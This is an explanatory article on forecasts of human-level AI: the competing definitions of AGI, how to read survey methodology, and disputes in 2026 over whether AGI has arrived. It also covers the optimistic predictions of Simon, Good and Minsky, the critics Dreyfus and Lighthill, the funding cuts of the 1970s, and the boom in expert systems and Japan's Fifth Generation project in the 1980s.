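# Overestimating how soon AI will reach human-level intelligence: the public, the companies and the evidence

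## What counts as overestimating the pace of AI

People have been predicting machines as intelligent as humans for about as long as computers have existed. Artificial intelligence (AI) became a research field in the 1950s, and some of its founders soon predicted when such machines would arrive. Company leaders, investors, professional forecasters and members of the public have since made their own predictions. Many of the predicted dates passed without such a machine, and the field gained a reputation for overconfidence. More recently, people have also underestimated AI, which has done some things, especially in mathematics, decades before most researchers thought it would. Judging whether a particular person overestimated the pace of AI therefore requires knowing what that person predicted, by when, and with how much confidence.

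### What the forecasts are about

Forecasts usually concern human-level AI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Companies and the press mostly call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. Survey researchers prefer high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which they define by performance at tasks, though the wording varies between surveys. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, list eight definitions in use, some of which differ widely.

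One of the most demanding definitions comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes manual tasks, so a machine that cannot wire a house does not qualify. Neither does one that works well but costs more than a person. The only exception is for tasks where being human is itself the advantage, such as jury service. An older survey wording, which Sarma and colleagues also list, required only that machines "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human".

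OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires "most" rather than "every", and it counts only work with economic value. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The same system could presumably meet the definition in one economy but not in another.

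ARC Prize, a foundation that builds puzzle-like tests for AI, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". By this definition, the criterion is learning, and what a system already knows counts for little.

Now take a machine that beats nearly everyone at mathematics and is unreliable at ordinary office work. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, came close to being one. The AGI Society, in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), collected its published scores: 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) in advanced mathematics, but 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which test AI agents on practical work. Under the 2023 survey's wording such a machine plainly fails, since one weak area is enough to sink it. Under OpenAI's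 charter the answer turns on how much of the economy consists of work like the practical tests, and proving theorems is a very small part of anyone's payroll. Set beside a typical individual, the machine looks much better, because few people could do the mathematics at all and plenty of them are unreliable in the office. (A score of 41.4% is not itself a comparison with people. An office worker might do worse.)

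ARC Prize's own test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of unfamiliar games without instructions. In its best set-up, Astra finished 96% of the levels in fewer moves than the median human player. A run in that set-up cost about $17,000. ARC Prize had paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, so the same money would have bought about 1,300 human attempts. Astra played better than the median person but cost more, and the survey's definition requires a machine to be both better and cheaper.

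One way around these disputes is to grade AI systems on a scale instead of asking whether they have reached human-level intelligence. Sarma and colleagues describe a scheme by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others that compares a system with a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. But a forecast still needs a threshold, and on a graded scale the forecaster has to choose it.

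### Earlier than the experts, or earlier than the event

Overestimating the pace of AI can mean expecting human-level AI earlier than experts do, or expecting it earlier than it arrives. People often confuse the two, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

Comparing a person with the experts is easy, because surveys supply the experts' dates. All it measures is disagreement, though. Grace and colleagues themselves warn against treating researchers' forecasts as a reliable guide to the truth, since knowing how to build AI is a different skill from forecasting it. The experts' dates also move. In the 2022 edition of the survey, researchers put the even-odds date for HLMI at 2060; a year later they put it at 2047. A member of the public who said "2047" in 2022 was thirteen years ahead of the experts, and by the end of 2023 she agreed with them exactly, without having changed her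 mind. (The wording of the question can shift researchers' answers by decades, too.)

A forecast can be checked against what happened only once the event has occurred or the deadline has passed, at which point forecasters call it resolved. "Human-level AI by 1985" resolved at the end of 1985, but in December 2026 it is still too soon to call "human-level AI by 2035" too early or too late, whatever experts think of it. Sarma and colleagues write that AGI has no resolved forecasts at all, because it is a one-time event that has not occurred. That seems too strong, since a forecast whose deadline has passed without AGI was wrong. But they are right that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI correctly.

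Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be proven wrong are those that were too early. A forecast of 1985 has already failed, but we cannot yet know whether a forecast of 2100 is seventy years too late. Any list of resolved forecasts will therefore consist of overestimates of the pace of AI, even if most people at the time expected human-level AI too late. The fact that all the forecasts on such a list erred in the same direction is not evidence of a general bias.

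Narrower, shorter-range questions avoid this problem, because forecasts about them can be shown to be either too early or too late. Grace and colleagues asked researchers when AI could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven for which a foundation offered a million dollars each. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 27 years, or by about 2050. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof for one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. According to the AGI Society, an unreleased OpenAI model found the proof and GPT-6 Astra then put it into a form that a computer can check. Measured against that computer-checked proof, the researchers' date was more than twenty years too late. It is less clear how much this tells us about forecasts of human-level AI. Sarma and colleagues caution that people who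 are accurate on short-range, well-specified questions may be poor at long-range, vague ones.

### Reading a group's date

A survey result like "2047" is a 50% date, the year by which a person or group thinks human-level AI is as likely as not to exist. To calculate theirs, Grace and colleagues collected three pairs of a year and a probability from each researcher, for instance a 10% chance by one year, 50% by another and 90% by a third. They fitted a smooth rising curve to each person's three points (a gamma distribution, which allows for a long tail of late dates), averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average crossed 50%.

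An invented group of three shows what the averaging does. Each person gives the chance that human-level AI will exist by a certain year.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 90% | 98% | 2030 |
| Ben | 20% | 40% | 50% | 2060 |
| Chloe | 5% | 20% | 32% | 2100 |
| Average | 25% | 50% | 60% | 2040 |

The group's date is 2040, twenty years before that of Ben, the middle member, because Ana's 90% raises the average probability so much. Averaging the three dates instead of the probabilities would give 2063. None of the three would have named 2040, so a headline that "experts expect human-level AI in 2040" would misdescribe everyone in the table.

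The group also would not be proved wrong if 2040 passed without human-level AI, because it gave only even odds of arrival by then. Showing that someone's 50% dates tend to be too early requires many such forecasts on different questions, and human-level AI will arrive at most once. A flat promise such as "we will have it by 2027" is much easier to check, which is one reason company leaders' promises are a better test of overestimation than surveys.

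### Capability and deployment

A prediction about AI can be wrong about capability, meaning what AI can do, or about deployment, meaning the actual use of AI in firms and daily life. Suppose a minister predicts that AI will do the nation's bookkeeping by 2030, and in 2030 people are still doing it. The minister may have misjudged what AI can do. Or AI may be able to keep the books, and the minister misjudged how fast firms would replace their software and how soon auditors would trust the results.

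Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability exists somewhere, usually inside the company that built it; firms put it into widely used products; and it begins to affect productivity or jobs on a large scale. The gaps between stages can be long, as when American factories first adopted electricity and productivity gains across the sector followed two to four decades later. The parallel may not hold for software, which spreads over the internet (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months). Still, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

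Even careful readers confuse capability with deployment. The 2023 survey also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, which it called full automation of labour. Researchers put the 50% date at 2116, 69 years after their date for HLMI. In their summary, which language models drafted and the human authors checked, Sarma and colleagues say this later milestone requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the survey's instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption". Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents ignored it. If so, part of the 69-year gap reflects expectations about deployment, even though the question was about capability.

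### Whether it has already arrived

In 2026 a number of prominent people maintained that AI had already reached human-level intelligence. The most careful case was a February comment in *Nature* by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. As Erika Johnson reported for the University of California San Diego, they start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They think it does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a human-like design or superhuman abilities. No individual person has the first two. They then assess the evidence in tiers. Large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, converse well enough to pass for people and perform at expert level in olympiad competitions and on doctoral-level problems. Only the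 top tier, revolutionary discovery, is still in question, and hardly any humans reach it. Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

Several philosophers were unpersuaded in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* Tim Maudlin raised the old counterexample of a look-up table big enough to hold a good answer to every question, which would behave perfectly without understanding anything. Will Conner complained that the four had brushed aside the idea that general intelligence needs goals of its own. In *AI and the human mind*, a reply in *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argued that the comparison with people is uneven, because we credit other people with intelligence only for lack of another explanation of what they do, while we can explain what language models do by the statistical prediction of text that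 engineers built them for.

These are objections to calling the machines intelligent, and they matter less for judging forecasts than they may seem to. Someone who predicted machines able to do people's work was right if the machines do the work, whatever goes on inside them. Daniel Story's objection on the same site is more damaging here. He pointed out that the four define AGI by the tasks humans can do, but call it a human-centred bias when critics mention tasks that need a body. Their definition therefore becomes narrower where the machines are weak. The comparison with one individual also sets a low bar. Nearly all the intellectual work that people do includes the work of every specialist and clerk, and Astra scored far lower on practical work than on mathematics.

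Later claims came with less argument. At Astra's launch Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to "about this model", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society noted that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both had a commercial interest, since Nvidia supplies OpenAI with chips. Brockman went further in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that for him personally "I do think we're there". In the same interview he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise. According to George Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026), Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig had already declared AGI present in 2023, arguing that language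 models were general even when they were not very good.

Those who deny it do so for different reasons. ARC Prize, whose test Astra had just beaten, said that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed and tidy, unlike the world. Astra scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own method of carrying its reasoning from one step to the next, but 62.7% with the plain interface that ARC Prize gives every model. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that there are trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks AGI is two to three years off, as Kanchwala reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* in October. The essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, because mathematics cannot adequately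 model the systems one would have to copy.

Whether an old forecast was right can depend on which of these positions one takes. Someone who said in 2015 that AGI would come by 2023 was right by Agüera y Arcas's standard and wrong by Walsh's. By the 2023 survey's definition, which includes the phrases "every task" and "more cheaply", every forecast whose deadline has passed was too early. The fair way to judge forecasters is by their own definition, if they gave one.

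## The founders' predictions, 1957 to 1973

The name "artificial intelligence" comes from the proposal for a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. Its four signatories, including John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Claude Shannon, thought that ten well-chosen people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language. Fifty years later McCarthy said the workshop had fallen short of his expectations mainly because "AI is harder than we thought". Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the remark in a review of early AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy. He tracked down many of the original texts for the review.

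Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made Dartmouth the first of five cases in their 2014 study of famous AI predictions. In the online version of that case, *AI prediction case study 1*, they warn against hindsight bias, which makes people think that past events could not have gone otherwise and that those present should have known. The Dartmouth proposal is hard to score in any case because it gave no date for human-level AI, though most of the predictions that followed did.

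### Simon and Newell's ten years

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, gave a talk at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America, whose members applied mathematics to management decisions. He had written it with the computer scientist Allen Newell. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), the printed version, made four predictions for the ten years ending in late 1967.

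They expected a computer to be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997, about thirty years later than predicted. The match was not for the title, but the clause about the rules seems to allow for that. A chess expert quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page recalled reading about the program behind the prediction and laughing "because I knew too much about chess".

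They also expected a computer to write music that critics would accept "as possessing considerable aesthetic value". It is hard to say when this came true. The ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois was already composing counterpoint in 1957, and "a competent judge" told Simon the result was interesting. Forty years later, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for Bach, but the audience was not a panel of critics and the program was imitating Bach's style. The prediction about psychology failed. They expected most theories in the field to take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about programs. Computer models became common in research on memory and reasoning, but most psychological theories are still verbal or statistical.

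The remaining prediction was that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Several results could be called the first to do so. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map, using a computer to check a very large number of cases. The theorem was important and the proof was new, but the two men had devised the argument, so it is hard to credit the computer with discovering it. The Robbins conjecture, a question about Boolean algebra from the 1930s, comes closer. William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory gave it to his program EQP on 2 October 1996, and eight days later the program produced a previously unknown proof. The theorem's importance is less clear. *breakthrough in AI*, a mailing-list post about the result, placed the problem on the fringe between mathematics proper and logic.

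There is no such doubt about the Navier–Stokes proof that an AI model found in September 2026. People had posed the question, but the prize problem allowed either answer, and the model discovered, in any ordinary sense of the word, which was right. The prediction therefore came true in 1996 on a generous reading and by September 2026 on a strict one. Simon and Newell had allowed ten years, but it took 39 or nearly 69.

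### What the early programs could do

Simon and Newell were extrapolating from programs that already ran. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints much of the talk. In it, Simon distinguishes well-structured problems, which a known calculation can solve, from ill-structured ones, which no practical calculation can. People handle ill-structured problems with heuristics, rules of thumb about what to try first. Simon reasoned that if a program could use heuristics too, intuition and learning were no longer exclusively human.

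His main example was the Logic Theorist, which he had written with Newell and J. C. Shaw to prove theorems in symbolic logic. The program worked backwards from its target, looking for formulas that would imply it and making each of them a new target, until it reached something already established. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*, one of them more elegantly than Whitehead and Russell had. Its makers listed the program as a co-author of their paper on the work, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected, according to *The Logic Theorist and its children*. Other programs played a fair game of checkers, told a written O from an A, and designed small electric motors. By 1960 a program for the IBM 704 was proving theorems in plane geometry at about the pace of Brooklyn high-school students and making similar mistakes, as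 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider reported in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*.

Simon warned his audience that successful programs of this sort were "still very few". They all worked on small problems with a handful of symbols and exact rules, and the forecast depended on the same methods working beyond such problems. A letter to the editor a few months later, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell*, offered forecasters a Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions."

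### Simon's twenty years

Simon (1965), in *The shape of automation for men and management*, predicted that it would take no more than twenty years for machines to become able to do "any work that a man can do". The book was a new edition of one from 1960, and Muehlhauser traces the sentence to that year, so the deadline was 1980. Writers who quote the prediction usually give 1985.

Muehlhauser also doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because the same passage predicts that people will keep many jobs, including rough physical work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. Simon based this prediction on comparative advantage, the principle that each party should do what it is relatively best at. For example, a surgeon who types faster than her secretary should still operate and leave the typing to him.

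Comparative advantage leaves people with work even when machines could do all of it, so the passage softens Simon's forecast of deployment but not his forecast of capability. The capability forecast was wrong in 1980 and would still be wrong today, since "any work" includes plumbing, which machines cannot yet do. It was less demanding than the 2023 survey's definition, though, because Simon said nothing about cost.

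### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, predicted AI well beyond human level. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) describes a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since those activities include designing machines, it would design better machines, leading to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine "within the twentieth century".

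Good's prediction did not come true, but he had claimed only better than even odds, so one miss is weak evidence about his judgement. The changes in his dates are stronger evidence. In 1959 he guessed 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from 1972 to 1989. In 1962 he said 1978, and in 1970 about 1994, give or take ten years. Between 1959 and 1970, his central date moved about 15 years later.

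Good explained his reasoning in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). Evolution took billions of years to produce a baby, and only the last million of them were in human form, so he concluded that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a machine to match a baby would cost many times more, and one to match the baby Newton only slightly more again. He used the number of neurons in the human cortex to estimate the cost at about $500 million, within a factor of ten either way. He admitted that he might be wrong, in which case people would have to make do with machines "merely fantastically useful for information retrieval", which could also translate languages and write poetry, most of it uninspired. He thought this outcome less likely, but it is a fair description of the chatbots of 2023. He also expected the first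 ultraintelligent machine to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". Today's systems run on artificial neural networks, so he was closer on the method than on the date.

### Minsky, and the quotation in *Life*

Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), cautiously predicted in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In a 1967 textbook he wrote that he was "convinced" that "within a generation" few areas of intellect would remain outside the machine's reach and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 or 30 years, the deadline fell in the 1990s, when computers were just beginning to beat chess champions and could not hold a conversation.

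The prediction most often held against Minsky comes from Darrach (1970), *Shaky, the first electronic person*, a *Life* magazine article about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. According to the article, Minsky promised "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in "from three to eight years". It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months its powers would be "incalculable". Colleagues Darrach consulted thought this was wishful, and many said "give us 15 years". These estimates put the deadlines between 1973 and 1985.

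There are good reasons to think Minsky never said it. Two histories of the field report that he denied the quotation immediately and in writing, and in an interview published in 1997 he said Darrach had made it up. Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said the article had many imaginary quotations. Darrach describes following the robot down a corridor as it searched room after room, but Raphael said the team was changing computers during the visit and never demonstrated anything. Darrach also misspelled the robot's name, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald".

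Minsky's denial does not settle much, because the quotation embarrassed him. He said later that his real view at the time had been McCarthy's joke that intelligent machines would take "from four to four hundred years", but Muehlhauser could find no source for Minsky saying so before 1981, nor could he find Minsky's written rebuttal. Still, the only evidence for the quotation is the account of one reporter whose other details were often wrong. It should not count as a prediction, unlike the one from 1967, which Minsky published himself.

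### The critics

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had worked on machine translation at MIT in the early 1950s, and by 1960 he had concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen," from a story about a boy who looks for his toy box and finds it. An English reader knows that this pen is a playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A translation program could not work this out from grammar alone. It would need to know the sizes of things and countless other facts, and Bar-Hillel thought it absurd to expect anyone to supply them all. The builders of language models eventually overcame this problem by training them on enormous quantities of text.

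In 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the National Academy of Sciences told the American government that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". People had to correct the machine's output, which made machine translation slower and more expensive than ordinary translation, and the country had no shortage of translators. The committee's argument was about value for money and had little to do with whether machines can think.

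Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, made a broader attack in "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation. He saw the same course of events in translation, chess and problem-solving: quick early success, then unexpected difficulty. He put the difficulty down to what people do without following steps. A good chess player sees at once which part of the board matters, and a listener ignores the irrelevant meanings of a word, while the programs had to search through the possibilities one by one. Someone who climbs a tree, Dreyfus remarked, could by the field's standards claim progress towards the moon. (Critics later called this mistake the first-step fallacy.)

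AI researchers mostly ignored Dreyfus. An exception was Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert, who replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus: A Budget of Fallacies* (1968). Dreyfus had also scorned chess programs and then lost to one in 1967, which did not help his case. Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers, but after reading the 1965 report he thought Dreyfus was largely right, for roughly the right reasons, though he found the wording sloppy. Dreyfus often says that something is impossible for a "digital computer" when he means a computer programmed by the methods of the day. Taken literally, the claim has failed, since neural networks run on digital computers and are very good at recognising patterns. But Dreyfus's forecast of where the methods of 1965 would lead was much better than Simon's.

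Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician, reviewed the field in 1972 for Britain's Science Research Council, which published his report in 1973. His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers ten options at each step faces 100,000 sequences after five steps and ten billion after ten, so a method that solves a toy problem can be useless on a real one. Heuristics were supposed to reduce these numbers, but Lighthill judged that they did so only where people had already put in detailed knowledge of the subject. The BBC televised a debate between him and three AI researchers in June 1973 (Maize, *How to fail and be successful*, 2021).

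### What happened to the money

According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, the American government cancelled all funding for translation projects after the ALPAC report, and Britain ended support for AI at all but two universities after the Lighthill report. DARPA, the American defence research agency, also cut its AI spending around 1973 or 1974. Many histories date the first AI winter, a collapse of funding and interest, from these years and attribute it to the broken promises.

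Overpromising explains some of the funding cuts better than others. Translation researchers did overpromise. In 1954, after a demonstration with 250 words and six rules of grammar, one of them said that the problem might be solved in three to five years. Twelve years later the committee reviewed what the funding had achieved, but nothing suggests that Simon's remarks about chess influenced it. In Britain the link is more direct, because Lighthill wrote that researchers' high hopes were very far from being realised. He also cited letters from respected scientists who expected all-purpose intelligence in the 1980s and machines cleverer than people by 2000, and he thought these predictions gave grounds for scepticism.

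DARPA's case is less clear. The Mansfield Amendment had required the agency to favour research with a military mission over basic research in all fields, not just AI. Funding for neural networks dried up for a different reason, after Minsky and Papert proved in a 1969 book that simple networks could not do certain things. The field as a whole did not shrink. The historian Nils Nilsson, who had worked on Shakey, says that the promise of applications kept overall funding up, and he counts 1975 to 1985 as boom years.

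The promises had also helped to bring in money. An essay in Technology's Stories argues that they were "rarely kept, and still absolutely essential" to the field's funding and development. If so, researchers would never have received some of the grants they lost in the 1970s without that early optimism.

### How typical the optimists were

Simon, Newell, Good and Minsky are easy to quote because they published dates. Muehlhauser notes that the great majority of early AI papers don't estimate when human-level machines would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala later analysed a database of 95 predictions, and a version of it contains only six early statements. People who thought human-level AI was a century away had little reason to write a paper saying so.

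Some well-placed people were unconvinced. Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that recognising patterns and translating might need a different type of computer, one in which no single component had a simple job. Two years later he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they came at all. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who later chaired ALPAC, heard Minsky bet in 1961 that the IBM 704 could be made to read print faster than a person. Pierce answered, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Licklider reported that an Air Force study group estimated machines could do much military thinking unaided by 1980. He wrote that this left perhaps fifteen years in which people and computers would have to work together, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

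The only survey from the period is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, reported by Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh. It asked when computers would show intelligence at adult human level. Of the 63 who answered, 27% chose 20 years or less and 42% chose more than 50. Muehlhauser reports that the remaining 32% chose between 20 and 50 years, but AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* points out that the poll seems to have offered no options between those two figures. If the middle group meant "about 50 years", nearly three quarters expected it to take 50 years or more. If they meant "some time before 50 years", most expected human-level AI by 2022. On either reading, about three quarters thought it would take more than 20 years.

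Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey of researchers, correctly argued in AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* that the 1972 poll refutes the popular joke that every year since Dartmouth, AI experts have said human-level AI is twenty years away. But the poll cannot show what researchers believed in 1957 or 1965, because by 1972 they had seen machine translation lose its funding and the ten-year deadline for Simon and Newell's predictions pass.

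Researchers in 1972 also had reasons to say that intelligent machines were far off. Michie and McCarthy were among ten who met at Lake Como that year to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), a historian at the Alan Turing Institute, shows that the group predicted risks from intelligent machines but said it was too early to act on them, a claim she calls disingenuous.

Muehlhauser concludes that AI hype peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that the best-known predictions have been exaggerated in retelling. The *Life* quotation supports the second claim, and the 1960 sentence supports it only in part. The predictions of 1957 and 1967 were wrong by decades even as originally published. Muehlhauser also considered whether he would have believed them at the time. He thinks he might well have if he had read for fewer than 15 hours and talked mostly to optimists. With more than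 40 hours of reading, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when he could have read Dreyfus's report.

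## Expert systems and Japan's Fifth Generation project in the 1980s

Lighthill had complained in 1973 that heuristics worked only where people had already put in detailed knowledge of the subject. By then some researchers were adopting this as their method. They set aside general problem-solving and wrote down what specialists know about one narrow subject, such as blood infections or computer parts. Companies and then governments put money into this work, and by the mid-1980s AI was in a commercial boom. The companies sold narrow systems, but the publicity, especially about Japan's national project, described machines that would reason like people.

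### How an expert system works

An expert system is a program that applies a specialist's knowledge, usually in the form of if–then rules. Suppose a company sells computers in parts and its sales staff keep forgetting some of them. A program to check the orders might have three rules:

- If the order has a disk drive but no disk controller, add a controller.
- If the order has a controller but no free slot to hold it, add an expansion cabinet.
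- If the order has an expansion cabinet but only one power supply, add another power supply.

A customer orders a disk drive, one power supply and a processor with no free slots. At first only the first rule applies, so the program adds a controller. The second rule then applies, so the program adds a cabinet, which makes the third rule apply. The program stops when no more rules apply. The inference engine, the part of the program that does the matching, contains no knowledge of computers, so it would attempt a diagnosis if it were given rules about infections instead.

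The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), a history of American government support for computing, traces the separation of a program's reasoning engine from its knowledge to MYCIN, a medical program that Stanford researchers built between 1972 and 1980. MYCIN grew out of DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules and rivalled expert chemists on certain classes of compound. Edward Feigenbaum, a former doctoral student of Simon's, started DENDRAL with two colleagues in 1965, and it took almost ten years to develop. The Stanford group also produced an "empty" MYCIN, which had the engine but no rules. Software companies then sold similar products, called shells, and customers had only to supply the knowledge.

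The best-known commercial system, XCON, did the job in the example. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University began building it, under the name R1, for the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1978, after the company's own attempts to program the task had failed. According to *Putting Knowledge to Work*, a 1980s report in Time magazine, XCON went into use in 1981, came to configure almost every Digital computer system and saved the company $25 million a year. Russell and Norvig's textbook gives $40 million a year by 1986. Both figures depend on a guess at what the company would have spent without XCON, but even the lower one is a large saving for a program that chooses parts.

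Other reported gains are harder to believe. In Software Memories' *AI memories*, a veteran of the software industry recalls a man from United Airlines telling a small conference in 1984 that a pricing system was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The writer assumed the man had misspoken, though others in the room took him seriously.

### Japan's announcement

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Earlier generations had differed in their components, from vacuum tubes to chips, but this one would process knowledge instead of data. The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in April 1982. Its director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, insisted on researchers under 35 and borrowed about forty of them, mostly from computer companies.

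The public promises went far beyond the engineering target. Feigenbaum and McCorduck (1984), in *The fifth generation*, a magazine version of their 1983 book, described computers for the 1990s that would hold conversations, understand speech and pictures, learn and make decisions, all abilities people had "always considered the exclusive province of human reason". Kahaner (1993), in *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, a report from the US Navy's research office in Tokyo, reproduced an account by Koichi Furukawa of Keio University, according to which the planners wanted a prototype with about a thousand processors working in parallel, carrying out between 100 million and one billion logical inferences a second. (An inference is roughly one step of the kind in the parts example.) A machine could meet that target without being able to hold a conversation. When John McCarthy visited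 the institute, he asked who was working on common sense, his own subject, and learned that nobody was.

Measured in yen, MITI spent about half of what it had announced for the Fifth Generation project. It had announced about $450 million of seed money, which it expected companies to match or even double. That was roughly 100 billion yen at the 1981 exchange rate of about 220 yen to the dollar. MITI eventually spent about 54 billion yen over eleven years, with 8 billion in the first three, 22 billion in the next four and the rest by the end of the 1992 budget year. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, converts the total to $416.54 million, which looks close to the plan only because the yen had risen so much since 1981.

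### The alarm in America and Britain

Feigenbaum and McCorduck wanted to alarm their American readers. They compared AI to the motor car in 1890, a handmade curiosity, and the Japanese to Henry Ford. They thought Japan might have an "unequivocal advantage" by the mid-1990s, while the United States had no national plan. They wrote that "in the end, we have no choice" and that Americans could decide only when to take part.

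They mixed two different claims. The first was that some machines already reasoned as well as the people who had instructed them, or better, which was defensible for a narrow task such as DENDRAL's. The second was that the world would soon have to reckon with universal access to machine intelligence "faster, deeper, better than human intelligence". They gave no date for this and no argument that adding rules would lead to it. To their credit, they reported that some of the companies that had lent researchers to the project did so under pressure from MITI and expected an international embarrassment.

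A group of American companies responded by founding the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research consortium in Austin, Texas. The larger response came from DARPA, the defence research agency that had cut its AI spending in the 1970s. It spent an extra $1 billion on its Strategic Computing Initiative between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland and Shiman's *Strategic Computing* (2002), a history that DARPA first commissioned and then stopped funding. The planned machines would run ten billion instructions a second to "see, hear, speak, and think like a human". DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, promoted the plan by linking it to President Reagan's defence build-up and to worries in Congress about Japanese competition. But many veterans of the programme told Roland and Shiman that advances in chips and computer design had been reason enough, so it is hard to say how much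 of the spending resulted from Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warnings.

The British government had withdrawn most of its support for AI after the Lighthill report. It reversed course in 1983 with the Alvey programme, which brought companies and universities together on computing research. The programme funded work on expert systems under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems".

### The warning of 1984

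The American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a panel at its 1984 meeting in Austin on whether expectations had run too high, transcribed in *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985). Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built XCON) opened with a worst case for the next five years, in which DARPA's self-driving vehicles "fail to roll", the Fifth Generation goes nowhere, every start-up fails, and "you can't get money for anything connected with AI". He said some people called this the "AI Winter". He did not think this scenario, or even a milder version of it, was likely.

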